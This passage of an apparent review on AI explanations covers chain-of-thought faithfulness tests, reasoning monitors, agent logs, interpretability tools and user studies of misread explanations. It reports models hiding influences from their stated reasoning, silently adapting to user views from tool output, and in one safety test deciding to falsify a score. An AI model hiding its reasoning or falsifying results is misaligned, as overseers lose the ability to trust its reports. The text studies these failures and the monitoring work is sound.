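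The table leaves out the sixth hint because it only moved the wrong option to the top of the list and added no text for the reasoning to mention. Over the other five, the average was 69.7%, and single models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models did not do noticeably better. The models were least likely to mention social pressure, which matters for the loan officer because a colleague's opinion is a more likely influence in an office than a stolen answer key.

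These rates are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but they don't show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the tests, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement.

The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. Young also scored the answers by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to three other language models. This raised the average to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under one method and first under the other. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model goes on to attribute its answer to something else. Young did not check either method against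 human judgements, so the true rate is uncertain.

The test has other limits. Adding any text may change a borderline answer, so some switches may not be due to what the hint said. Most hints in these experiments were wrong, and models may treat helpful ones differently. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Even a perfect score would cover only the influences researchers thought to plant.

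The final answer shown to the user tends to be less complete than the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that replies to multiple-choice questions are often too short to discuss influences. Either way, a user who sees only the reply is likely to miss those influences.

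### Whether a reader can use the reasoning

A chain of thought that leaves things out can still help a reader if it reveals enough for a person or a second AI system to catch a fault. Researchers call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) says that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Li, Ma and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or the reverse. In one of their studies, language models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three other language models judged each analysis using the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct solution. The jury gave the right verdict ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") on 42% of the main model's analyses. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across all three models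 tested, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

One of those analyses claimed that a certain character in the input would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury could read the reasoning but missed the error and accepted the claim unanimously. Two human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at that character. The samples were small, with 54 to 59 usable cases per model, and a human expert with the same material did considerably better than the jury, so the result can't be extended to all readers.

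In the other study, hints from an authority changed some answers, and a monitor that read the chain of thought correctly separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the experiment gives no evidence that reading the reasoning helped. This is the same problem as crediting an explanation with a benefit that came from the advice.

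### Training a model to describe itself

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, developers could add training that does. They would need correct descriptions to train on, which *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) obtained by experimenting on the model.

In one experiment, researchers used the results of the hint test as training data. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions ending in a line such as "Hint: A", then removed the line and recorded whether the answer changed. Using these records as the ground truth, they trained a copy of the model to predict whether each answer would change without the hint, and to what.

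In another experiment, the team ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced part of its internal activity with activity recorded when it ran on "Rome is the capital of". The trained copy had to predict whether the model would still answer "France" and, if not, what it would answer.

| Who predicts what Qwen3-8B will do | Hint removed: whole prediction right | Hint removed: resulting answer right | Activity replaced: whole prediction right |
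|---|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 90.6% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a different model with the same training | 58.1% | 71.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 35.3% | 5.0% |

Without the training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the team had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. The 8.9% in the table understates its performance, because it named the right answer in 96.4% of the cases where nothing changed. Even at the trained copy's 83.4%, about one report in six was wrong.

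A third task was to describe what a given pattern of internal activity responds to, such as the names of cities. The reference answers were existing descriptions that other software had generated. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to those descriptions, compared with 58.5 for a method that found the most similar pattern in the training data and copied its description. The reference descriptions contain errors, so a perfect score would have required reproducing those errors. On a separate measure of how well a description predicts when the pattern is active, the trained model's descriptions did at least as well as the reference ones.

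Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, because a trained copy of a model generally explains it better than other models do. But this advantage may come more from the similarity between the two models than from self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, described the patterns of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B's own copy did (77.0). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 until the team trained a translation between the two models' internal representations, which raised its score to 74.1.

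The trained copy is a kind of amortised explainer that answers in words, so it too can be wrong about a particular case. For a single known hint, it is better to run the original model again without the hint, which takes one extra call and shows directly whether the answer changes. The copy's predictions would save more calls when hundreds of passages might have mattered, but the team tested only one short hint in a fixed format. The copy explains the original model as it was before the training, so a lender would have to keep both models.

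The team recommends checking such reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high, and warns that more accurate self-descriptions could lead people to trust a model too much. Goel and colleagues report extending the idea by training an add-on that describes in words how further training has changed a model. This might help a lender understand what an update did.

### Agentic interpretability: the model as a teacher

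Accurate reports are of little use to someone who can't follow them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should teach people how they work. The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, define agentic interpretability by three components:

- Proactive assistance: the model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, without waiting for the right question.
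- Multi-turn interaction: understanding develops over a long conversation.
- A mutual mental model: the language model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user forms a better picture of the language model.

Kim and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical talking version of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. The example builds on earlier work in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero. The imagined program notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new concept under a made-up name, such as "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and answers the player's questions.

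Researchers could test whether the player has understood a concept by showing new positions, asking whether the concept applies, and comparing the replies with the program's. Where the program can't supply the right answers, Kim and colleagues would measure results, such as a rise in the player's chess rating. A higher rating would be weaker evidence that the player understands the program, because a player can improve through good puzzles without learning how AlphaZero chooses its moves.

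Such a teacher might detect the loan officer's mistaken belief that recent loans always count against an applicant, and bring up a case where one helped. With the dashboards and most of the conversational explainers, the officer has to ask. The teacher could also reach the applicants whom most explanation tools overlook. But the proposal includes no experiment, and in the study by He and colleagues, people who used a free-form conversational agent were the worst at rejecting wrong advice. A teacher that has information about what a learner already believes could make an incorrect account even more persuasive.

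Kim and colleagues concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model. Because it focuses on interaction, it may miss important behaviour, so it may be a poor choice for high-stakes uses in which a model might deceive its users. For those uses, they prefer methods that inspect the model's internals. They also suggest that researchers combine the two by altering parts of the network while questioning the model about the effects, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A deceptive model would then have to give answers consistent with what the researchers could observe.

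Kim and colleagues acknowledge an obstacle besides deception: models often don't know why they perform well on one task and badly on another, just as native speakers can't state the grammar rules they follow. They hope that a model and its user could work out the reasons together by trying examples. Much of the explanation would then come from the examples, which anyone can check by running the model.

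Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, raise two objections. First, each explanation depends on the questions the user asked, which makes it hard to reproduce a result or compare two methods fairly. Second, a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and a model may invent an explanation, especially when asked about its own limitations.

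Kim and colleagues anticipated the difficulty with reproducibility. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners and ending each conversation with a written report that others can examine. The stand-ins would make experiments easy to repeat, but what confuses a real loan officer may not confuse a simulated one. Even with a report for an auditor to check, two refused applicants could still get different accounts of the same rule. Neither measure addresses the objection about unfaithful accounts. That would require tests like the hint test within the conversation, in which researchers plant an influence that the teacher ought to disclose.

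### Explaining a long series of actions

All the tests so far concern a single answer. In an AI agent, however, a language model plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web searches or a company's databases. A coding agent, for example, reads through a whole project, edits several files, runs the program and adjusts its plan to the result. If a project that worked yesterday fails today, the user may want to know why, and the cause may not be a single decision.

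Suppose an agent processes loan applications. In step 1 it reads a bank statement and records a monthly income of 3,000 euros as a yearly one. In step 2 it stores the figure, in step 4 it compares the figure with the applicant's debts, and in step 7 it writes a refusal. When the applicant asks for reasons, the agent replies that the repayments are too high for the income. This is a faithful account of step 7, but it is useless to the applicant because the mistake happened in step 1 and every later step was reasonable given the wrong figure.

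Zhu and colleagues say this delay between an error and the visible failure is one of the main reasons existing methods fall short. They also argue that Shapley values are poorly suited to agents, because most subsets of an agent's components fail completely or produce no meaningful result. Without the part that reads documents, for example, the parts that plan and act have nothing to work with. This argument concerns measuring how much each component contributes, so an analyst could still use SHAP to explain a credit score that the agent obtained in one of its steps.

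Counterfactuals also become harder. If someone corrects the income in step 1 and restarts the agent, it may use different tools and skip the debt check, so the new run can't be compared with the old one step by step. Randomness in the model's word choice can have the same effect, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be repeated harmlessly.

An agent also gathers much of its information itself, which seems to affect what it mentions in its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained a cue about the user's own views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. The cue was either a plain summary or a set of raw records, such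 as emails and notes, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

The team set a stricter standard than the hint test. Mentioning the preference wasn't enough; the reasoning had to state the decision to tailor the answer to it. If $C$ is the share of answers that follow the cue, and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then the share that follow the cue silently is

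$$U=C\,(1-V).$$

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning mentions it in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers adapt to the user without any mention of it in the reasoning.

All 15 models stated the decision in their reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool than when identical text came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Silent adaptation was 3 to 21 points more common with tools. The models also stated the decision less often when given raw records than when given plain summaries, even when they had rated the two as almost equally clear.

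Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between user and tool cues in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because silent adaptation to the user's message increased, which is not an improvement. A second AI system that read the transcripts detected adaptation only moderately well, ranking an adapted answer above another one 71% to 73% of the time. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably help it when the cue came from a tool.

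These experiments used a single tool call that the researchers had written in advance, so they don't show what happens over dozens of steps. Some answers may also have matched the user's side by coincidence. The team reduced this risk by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue, but a model without a firm position will still sometimes pick the user's side by chance when it has to choose. The difference between the two channels is more reliable than the absolute rates because the cue was worded the same way in both.

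The loan agent's logs should record what each tool returned as well as what the agent wrote. An investigator could then compare the bank statement with the figure stored in step 2 and locate the error without relying on the agent's account. Zhu and colleagues report that few systems in use keep such detailed logs. They call for tools that can trace an error over time and across components, and separate one user's request from many others running at once.

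Zhu and colleagues also want to judge these tools by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, starting with artificial agents that have planted faults. Researchers already use this kind of error-finding test for predictive models. In a test for agents, an investigator would receive the log of a refusal and try to name the step that caused it, with and without the tool. Zhu and colleagues have not yet built the tools or run such a test.

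## What do tools that read a model's internal activity add?

A detailed log shows what a loan-processing agent read and wrote, but not what happened in between, when the language model turned each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updated them layer by layer. Anyone who can record these numbers can look in them for information that doesn't appear in the model's answer. They can also change some of the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

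Many questions can be answered without reading a model's internal activity. To find out whether an applicant's name affects a decision, a lender can change the name and run the model again. But this works only if someone already suspects the name. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case in which nobody knew what to vary. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, such as Russian. A tool that puts activations into words indicated that the model was representing the writer as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language.

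Reading activations requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A lender that rents a language model from a provider usually receives only text, so it would have to rely on the provider's analysis or switch to an open-weight model. Most of these tools also need training or fitting for each model, and updating the model can make them unreliable.

### Probes answer one prepared question

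The simplest tool is a linear probe, a formula that estimates from the activations whether the model is representing a particular fact. To build one for "the applicant is a woman", a developer runs the model on many applications for which the answer is known and records the activations at one layer. The developer then fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability.

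In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the previous section, $h$ has 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 8 billion. Probes are therefore fast enough to check every token while the model is generating text.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. It could detect an applicant's gender from traces of their name and occupation even if gender had no effect on the decision. To test for an effect, the developer can shift the activations in the direction of $w$ and see whether the decision changes. A probe also detects only what it was built to detect, so it would not have revealed the cause of the Russian replies unless someone had already thought of it.

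### Concept bottleneck models predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is built with a readable intermediate step. It scores an input, usually an image, on a set of named concepts, then predicts from those scores.

Suppose a model for skin lesions scores an image 0.9 for "clustered brown dots" and 0.8 for "uneven colour", and calculates the risk of melanoma as 0.5 × dots + 0.4 × colour, which gives 0.77. A doctor who sees that the dots are pen marks can set their score to zero, which lowers the risk to 0.32. With an ordinary neural network, the doctor could reject the prediction but not correct the mistake behind it.

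Experts or language models usually choose the concepts in advance, and their list may leave out something the task requires. In March 2026, MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* reported on a method by De Santis, Tong and colleagues that takes the concepts from an image model that has already learned the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder extracts the most relevant patterns from the model's internal activity.
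2. A language model that can process images describes each pattern in plain words and records which of these concepts appear in each training image.
3. The researchers use these records to train a module that recognises the concepts.
4. They insert the module into the original model, which must then base each prediction on only five concepts.

The limit of five keeps explanations short and is also meant to reduce information leakage, in which a model uses information that the concept names don't convey. For example, if images from one hospital score 0.91 for "brown dots" and images from another score 0.90, the model could use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, while a doctor would see only a high score for brown dots. The researchers still list leakage as a problem to solve.

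In tests on bird species and skin lesions, the method was more accurate than other concept bottleneck models but less accurate than opaque models, so a hospital would have to give up some accuracy to get the explanations. It would also have to use the converted model, because the explanations apply to that model's predictions and not to the original's. MIT News reports no test of whether doctors make better decisions with the five concepts.

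Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) also combine concept bottlenecks with sparse autoencoders, for language models and models that handle both images and text. They argue that existing interpretability tools don't meet users' needs. A sparse autoencoder finds whatever patterns the model has learned, and these may not include the concept a user wants to ask about.

### How an attribution graph traces one answer

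An attribution graph maps the steps inside a language model that lead to one token of its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these graphs. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a map of neurons would be hard to read.

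The team therefore trains a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of internal patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. (Researchers call these patterns "features", but they are not features in the sense of an applicant's income.) Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\text{a penalty for active patterns},$$

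where $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's imitation of it. Researchers then name each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

To explain one answer, they run the prompt and record which patterns are active. The imitation is imperfect, so they add its errors back in as "error nodes" and hold the attention layers fixed. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model. The strength of the connection from pattern $s$ to pattern $t$ is

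$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

the activity of $s$ multiplied by the weight between them. The connections into a pattern add up to its total input. If a pattern for Texas receives 3.0 from a pattern for Dallas, 1.0 from one for "state" and 0.5 from an error node, its input is 4.5, and the graph can't explain the last 0.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes those with little influence on the answer. The remaining graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers explore it in an interactive viewer, where they click on a node to see its connections and example texts, and group similar nodes under one label.

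### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

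Changing the prompt doesn't show whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has simply memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. If the city is Oakland, the model should answer "Sacramento", but it could have memorised that link too. The attribution graph shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", which meet at "say Austin". It also shows a shortcut that bypasses the two-step reasoning, so both explanations are partly right.

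The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested its main steps by changing the activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, while "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
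| Replace "Texas" with the "California" patterns from the Oakland prompt | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most informative because the answer followed the state that the researchers had inserted, even though the prompt still said Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, which a test of inputs and outputs couldn't have shown directly. Effects on other internal patterns are weaker evidence because the researchers' method of making these changes guarantees some of those effects in advance. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

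### How much a graph explains, and how long it takes to read

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the substitute without error nodes. For a small 18-layer research model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. This is a severe test, because one error early in the calculation can spoil every later step. The 50% figure doesn't mean that the graphs explain half of the model's behaviour.

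To check the graph's connections, they suppressed patterns in the original model and compared the effects on other patterns with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful but imperfect guide to which patterns affect which others. When they compared whole sets of changes in the original and the substitute, the results were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that.

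Making a graph readable also means leaving more out. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one invented acronym to different sizes and scored how much of the input to its important nodes remained explained. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

Attribution graphs cannot fully explain some answers. Given three options for the year the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B and a pattern that marks the correct option, but did not show why 1945 was correct. The model identifies the correct option in its attention layers, which the method holds fixed. The hint tests in the previous section also used multiple-choice questions, so an attribution graph might miss how a hint changed the answer.

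A graph also normally shows only active patterns, although an inactive one may be the cause of the model's answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" patterns. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, researchers would need to know why those patterns were inactive.

Reading a graph is slow even when the method works. According to Anthropic, it takes people a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan application may have several hundred words, and each graph explains only one token of the reply. A developer might spend a day finding out why a model made one important mistake, but a loan officer couldn't do this for every applicant.

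Researchers outside Anthropic can use the method too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular open-weight models, with a viewer on the website Neuronpedia. The library can also change a model's internal patterns to test a graph, according to its download page (PyPI, *circuit-tracer*). But it works only with models for which someone has already trained a transcoder.

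### Turning activations into words

Other methods replace the graph with text. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced in July, produces a ranked list of words for each token and layer. It is based on how a small change in an activation affects what the model writes at that point or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

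$$J_{\ell}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer activation at the same or a later token $t'$. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by $J_{\ell}$ and applies the step the model normally uses to score its next word. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model write, on average across many contexts.

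*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026), a summary of the research, describes a test in which a model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered "8" without naming the animal, but the lens listed "spider" partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". As in the Dallas example, the intermediate step affected the answer.

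However, the patterns the lens identifies account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, the researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns. The model then identified the passage as French but, when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish. A habit that works in the same automatic way, such as a bias against certain names, might not appear in the lens's word list.

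The lists also need interpretation. The standard lens identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can't identify a phrase such as "debt-to-income ratio". Its output is mostly unreadable for roughly the first third of the layers. In one safety test, "realistic" appeared while the model was deciding to falsify a score. Anthropic thinks the model probably intended to make the false data plausible, but the word alone doesn't establish that.

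Natural language autoencoders, the tool that helped to explain the Russian replies, produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the language model. One receives an activation and describes it in words, while the other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, measured by

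$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The versions in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can help with reconstruction and still contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens. Readers can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but not its claims about the model's unspoken reasoning.

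The researchers look for independent evidence for those claims. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool and relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this.

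Users with a specific question can ask an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues try to make these tools work for questions very unlike those in their training. A developer might ask whether the model is treating the applicant as a foreigner. But the question suggests an answer, and the oracle may adopt it without finding support for it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording the questions shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

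*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. A correct answer then reveals nothing about the model's own processing, because anyone reading the text could give the same answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts during further training, so a negative answer isn't conclusive either.

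### Which tools can keep up with the model?

Some of these methods add almost nothing to the time a model takes to answer, while others are practical only for selected cases afterwards.

| Method | Preparation for each model | When it can run | Work for each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples for each question | While the model answers | One weighted sum |
| Concept bottleneck | Converting or training the model | As part of the prediction | Little beyond the prediction |
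| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts | While the model answers | One matrix multiplication and a score for every word in the vocabulary |
| Activation oracle | Training a copy of the model | At selected moments | A written answer to each question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two copies of the model | Afterwards, on selected tokens | Hundreds of tokens of text per activation |
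| Attribution graph | Training a transcoder | Afterwards | Computing the graph, then hours of reading |

For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, one reading with the Jacobian lens would take about 540 million multiplications, or 7% of what the model needs to process a token. Most of these multiplications are used to score the roughly 128,000 entries in the vocabulary, so checking for a few chosen words would take far fewer.

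A natural language autoencoder needs far more compute. If each description is 300 tokens long, describing every token of a 1,000-token answer at one layer requires generating 300,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training.

Much of the computing for attribution graphs happens before the first explanation, when a developer trains a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-weight version. With 100 chips, the larger job would take about a day and a half. As with an amortised explainer, the training is worthwhile only if the developer uses the transcoder many times before the model changes.

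A fast reading still has to make sense to the person who receives it. The experiments described here on attribution graphs, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders tested whether the tools reflect what happens inside the model, not whether they help loan officers or applicants understand its decisions better. In Anthropic's audit experiment, natural language autoencoders raised the rate at which auditors found a model's hidden motivation from under 3% to between 12% and 15%, but the auditors were AI agents.

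Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network, a tool more directly connected to ordinary users. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, it expresses a driving model's reasoning in concepts without changing how the car drives. It is meant to help people anticipate errors, such as a car braking for no apparent reason and blocking an emergency vehicle. A passenger who had to react in time would need a few familiar concepts rather than a graph.

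## What keeps people from misreading or over-trusting explanations?

An accurate explanation can still mislead its reader. Suppose a loan officer sees a Shapley value of zero for an applicant's recent loan and concludes that the loan made no difference, although the lender would have refused the applicant without it. The officer has misread the explanation by drawing a conclusion it doesn't support. Another officer barely looks at the chart and approves the applicant because advice that comes with reasons seems trustworthy. If the advice is wrong, this is overreliance. The two failures need different remedies, because a lesson on Shapley values wouldn't prevent overreliance and suspicion of the AI wouldn't teach anyone to read a chart.

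### Answers that the explanation doesn't contain

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied misreading by interviewing nine people who had no training in machine learning but had once applied for a credit card. Each examined the case of "Alex", who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network had scored him 31, and he needed 50 for approval. Participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves in turn. For each, they had to say which features had affected the score most, whether one feature's current value had helped or hurt, whether increasing a feature would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

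None of the three explanations can answer all four questions. Participants generally read each explanation correctly, but when it didn't contain the answer to a question, they seldom noticed and instead made up a rule for working out the answer.

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Assumption behind it | People who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | How the score would respond to a change | The sign and size of a contribution show the effect of changing the feature | 4 of 9 |
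| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | The features in the smallest change are the most important | 7 of 9 |
| ICE curves | Which features mattered most | A feature with a steeper or more striking curve is more important | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curves | How other applicants' scores would respond | Everyone's curves look the same | 9 of 9 |

In the loan model, an officer who made the last assumption would tell a low earner that a recent loan helps, even though it lowers that person's score from 0.70 to 0.10.

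Xuan and colleagues accepted another doubtful assumption. All nine participants added up the effects from several ICE curves to predict what would happen if Alex changed several features at once, and the researchers counted this as a supported conclusion. Adding the effects is safe only if the features don't interact. For the applicant with a high income and a recent loan, removing the loan would lower the score by 0.20, and a low income would lower it by 0.60. Adding the two effects predicts an impossible score of −0.10, but the model gives a low earner without a recent loan a score of 0.70.

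The researchers call such explanations "leaky", after a term from software development. A simple chart hides how the software produced it, but readers need those details as soon as they ask about something the chart doesn't directly show.

Further explanations did not reliably correct the mistakes. Participants next saw all three explanations on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Many kept using the explanation they liked best and treated the others as confirmation. One had judged the features' importance from the ICE curves, found that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that ICE curves could be used that way. Participants then questioned a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. They got the right information, but often still believed that the original chart could have provided it. One read about the SHAP chart but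 still insisted on using the ICE curves to rank features.

### Stating the limits of the chart on the screen

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that tries to correct the false assumption as well as answer the question. Suppose the loan officer is looking at the SHAP chart and asks whether the lender would still approve the applicant without the recent loan. The system works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the officer wants to know, which is the effect of a change.
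2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can show this, and finds that it can't.
3. It explains that the chart divides up the current score and doesn't predict what happens if a feature changes.
4. It adds an ICE curve, on which the score falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and explains why this curve answers the question.

The conversational explainers described earlier go almost directly from the first step to the last. For the steps in between, Xuan and colleagues wrote an entry for each explanation method that covers its purpose, how it works and which conclusions it does not support. GPT-5.1, a language model, compares the question with the entry, while ordinary programs compute the explanations. In a check of 100 questions, GPT-5.1 chose the right program for 83.

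The team tested the system on 316 people, half with SHAP charts and half with ICE curves. Within each half, one group saw the chart with a brief note on what it shows. A second group could also question a version of the chatbot that stated the chart's limits but offered no further explanation. A third used the full system. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Six of the questions could not be answered from the chart, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

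| | Chart and note | Chatbot that states limits | Full Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: unanswerable questions recognised | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE: unanswerable questions recognised | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP: answerable questions answered correctly | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

All differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. The full system also improved people's answers to the answerable questions, by 12.8 percentage points with SHAP charts and 13.4 with ICE curves, so they hadn't simply learned to reply "cannot tell" to everything. Accuracy over all ten questions rose from 40.1% to 72.0% with ICE curves and, according to the paper, from 49.3% to 76.0% with SHAP charts. The SHAP totals don't match the figures in the table, which imply 44.3% and 71.6%, but the improvement is about 27 points either way.

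Part of the chatbots' advantage over the chart alone may come from the instructions. The researchers told the chatbot users, but not the others, to find out what the explanation "can or cannot provide", and suggested questions much like those in the test. Both chatbot groups saw these instructions, so the instructions don't explain why the full system did better than the version that only stated limits. That difference suggests that correcting a mistake works better when people also learn where to find the right answer.

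Users of the full system spent 16.2 minutes on the study, compared with 10.1 minutes for those who had only the chart. They rated their chatbot as more useful than users of the limits-only version rated theirs. With SHAP charts, hearing only about the limits led people to rate the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did.

The experiment required participants to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant. In an office, someone who is wrongly sure that zero means "no effect" has no reason to ask about it, so the system can't detect the mistake. A list of common misreadings under each chart would reach that person too, but Xuan and colleagues expected a full list to overload readers and did not test one. They also did not test whether people who understand an explanation's limits make better decisions.

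### Making people think before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence, and rarely judge each explanation on its merits. The researchers borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision to make them think. In medicine, the interruption can be a checklist or a compulsory pause.

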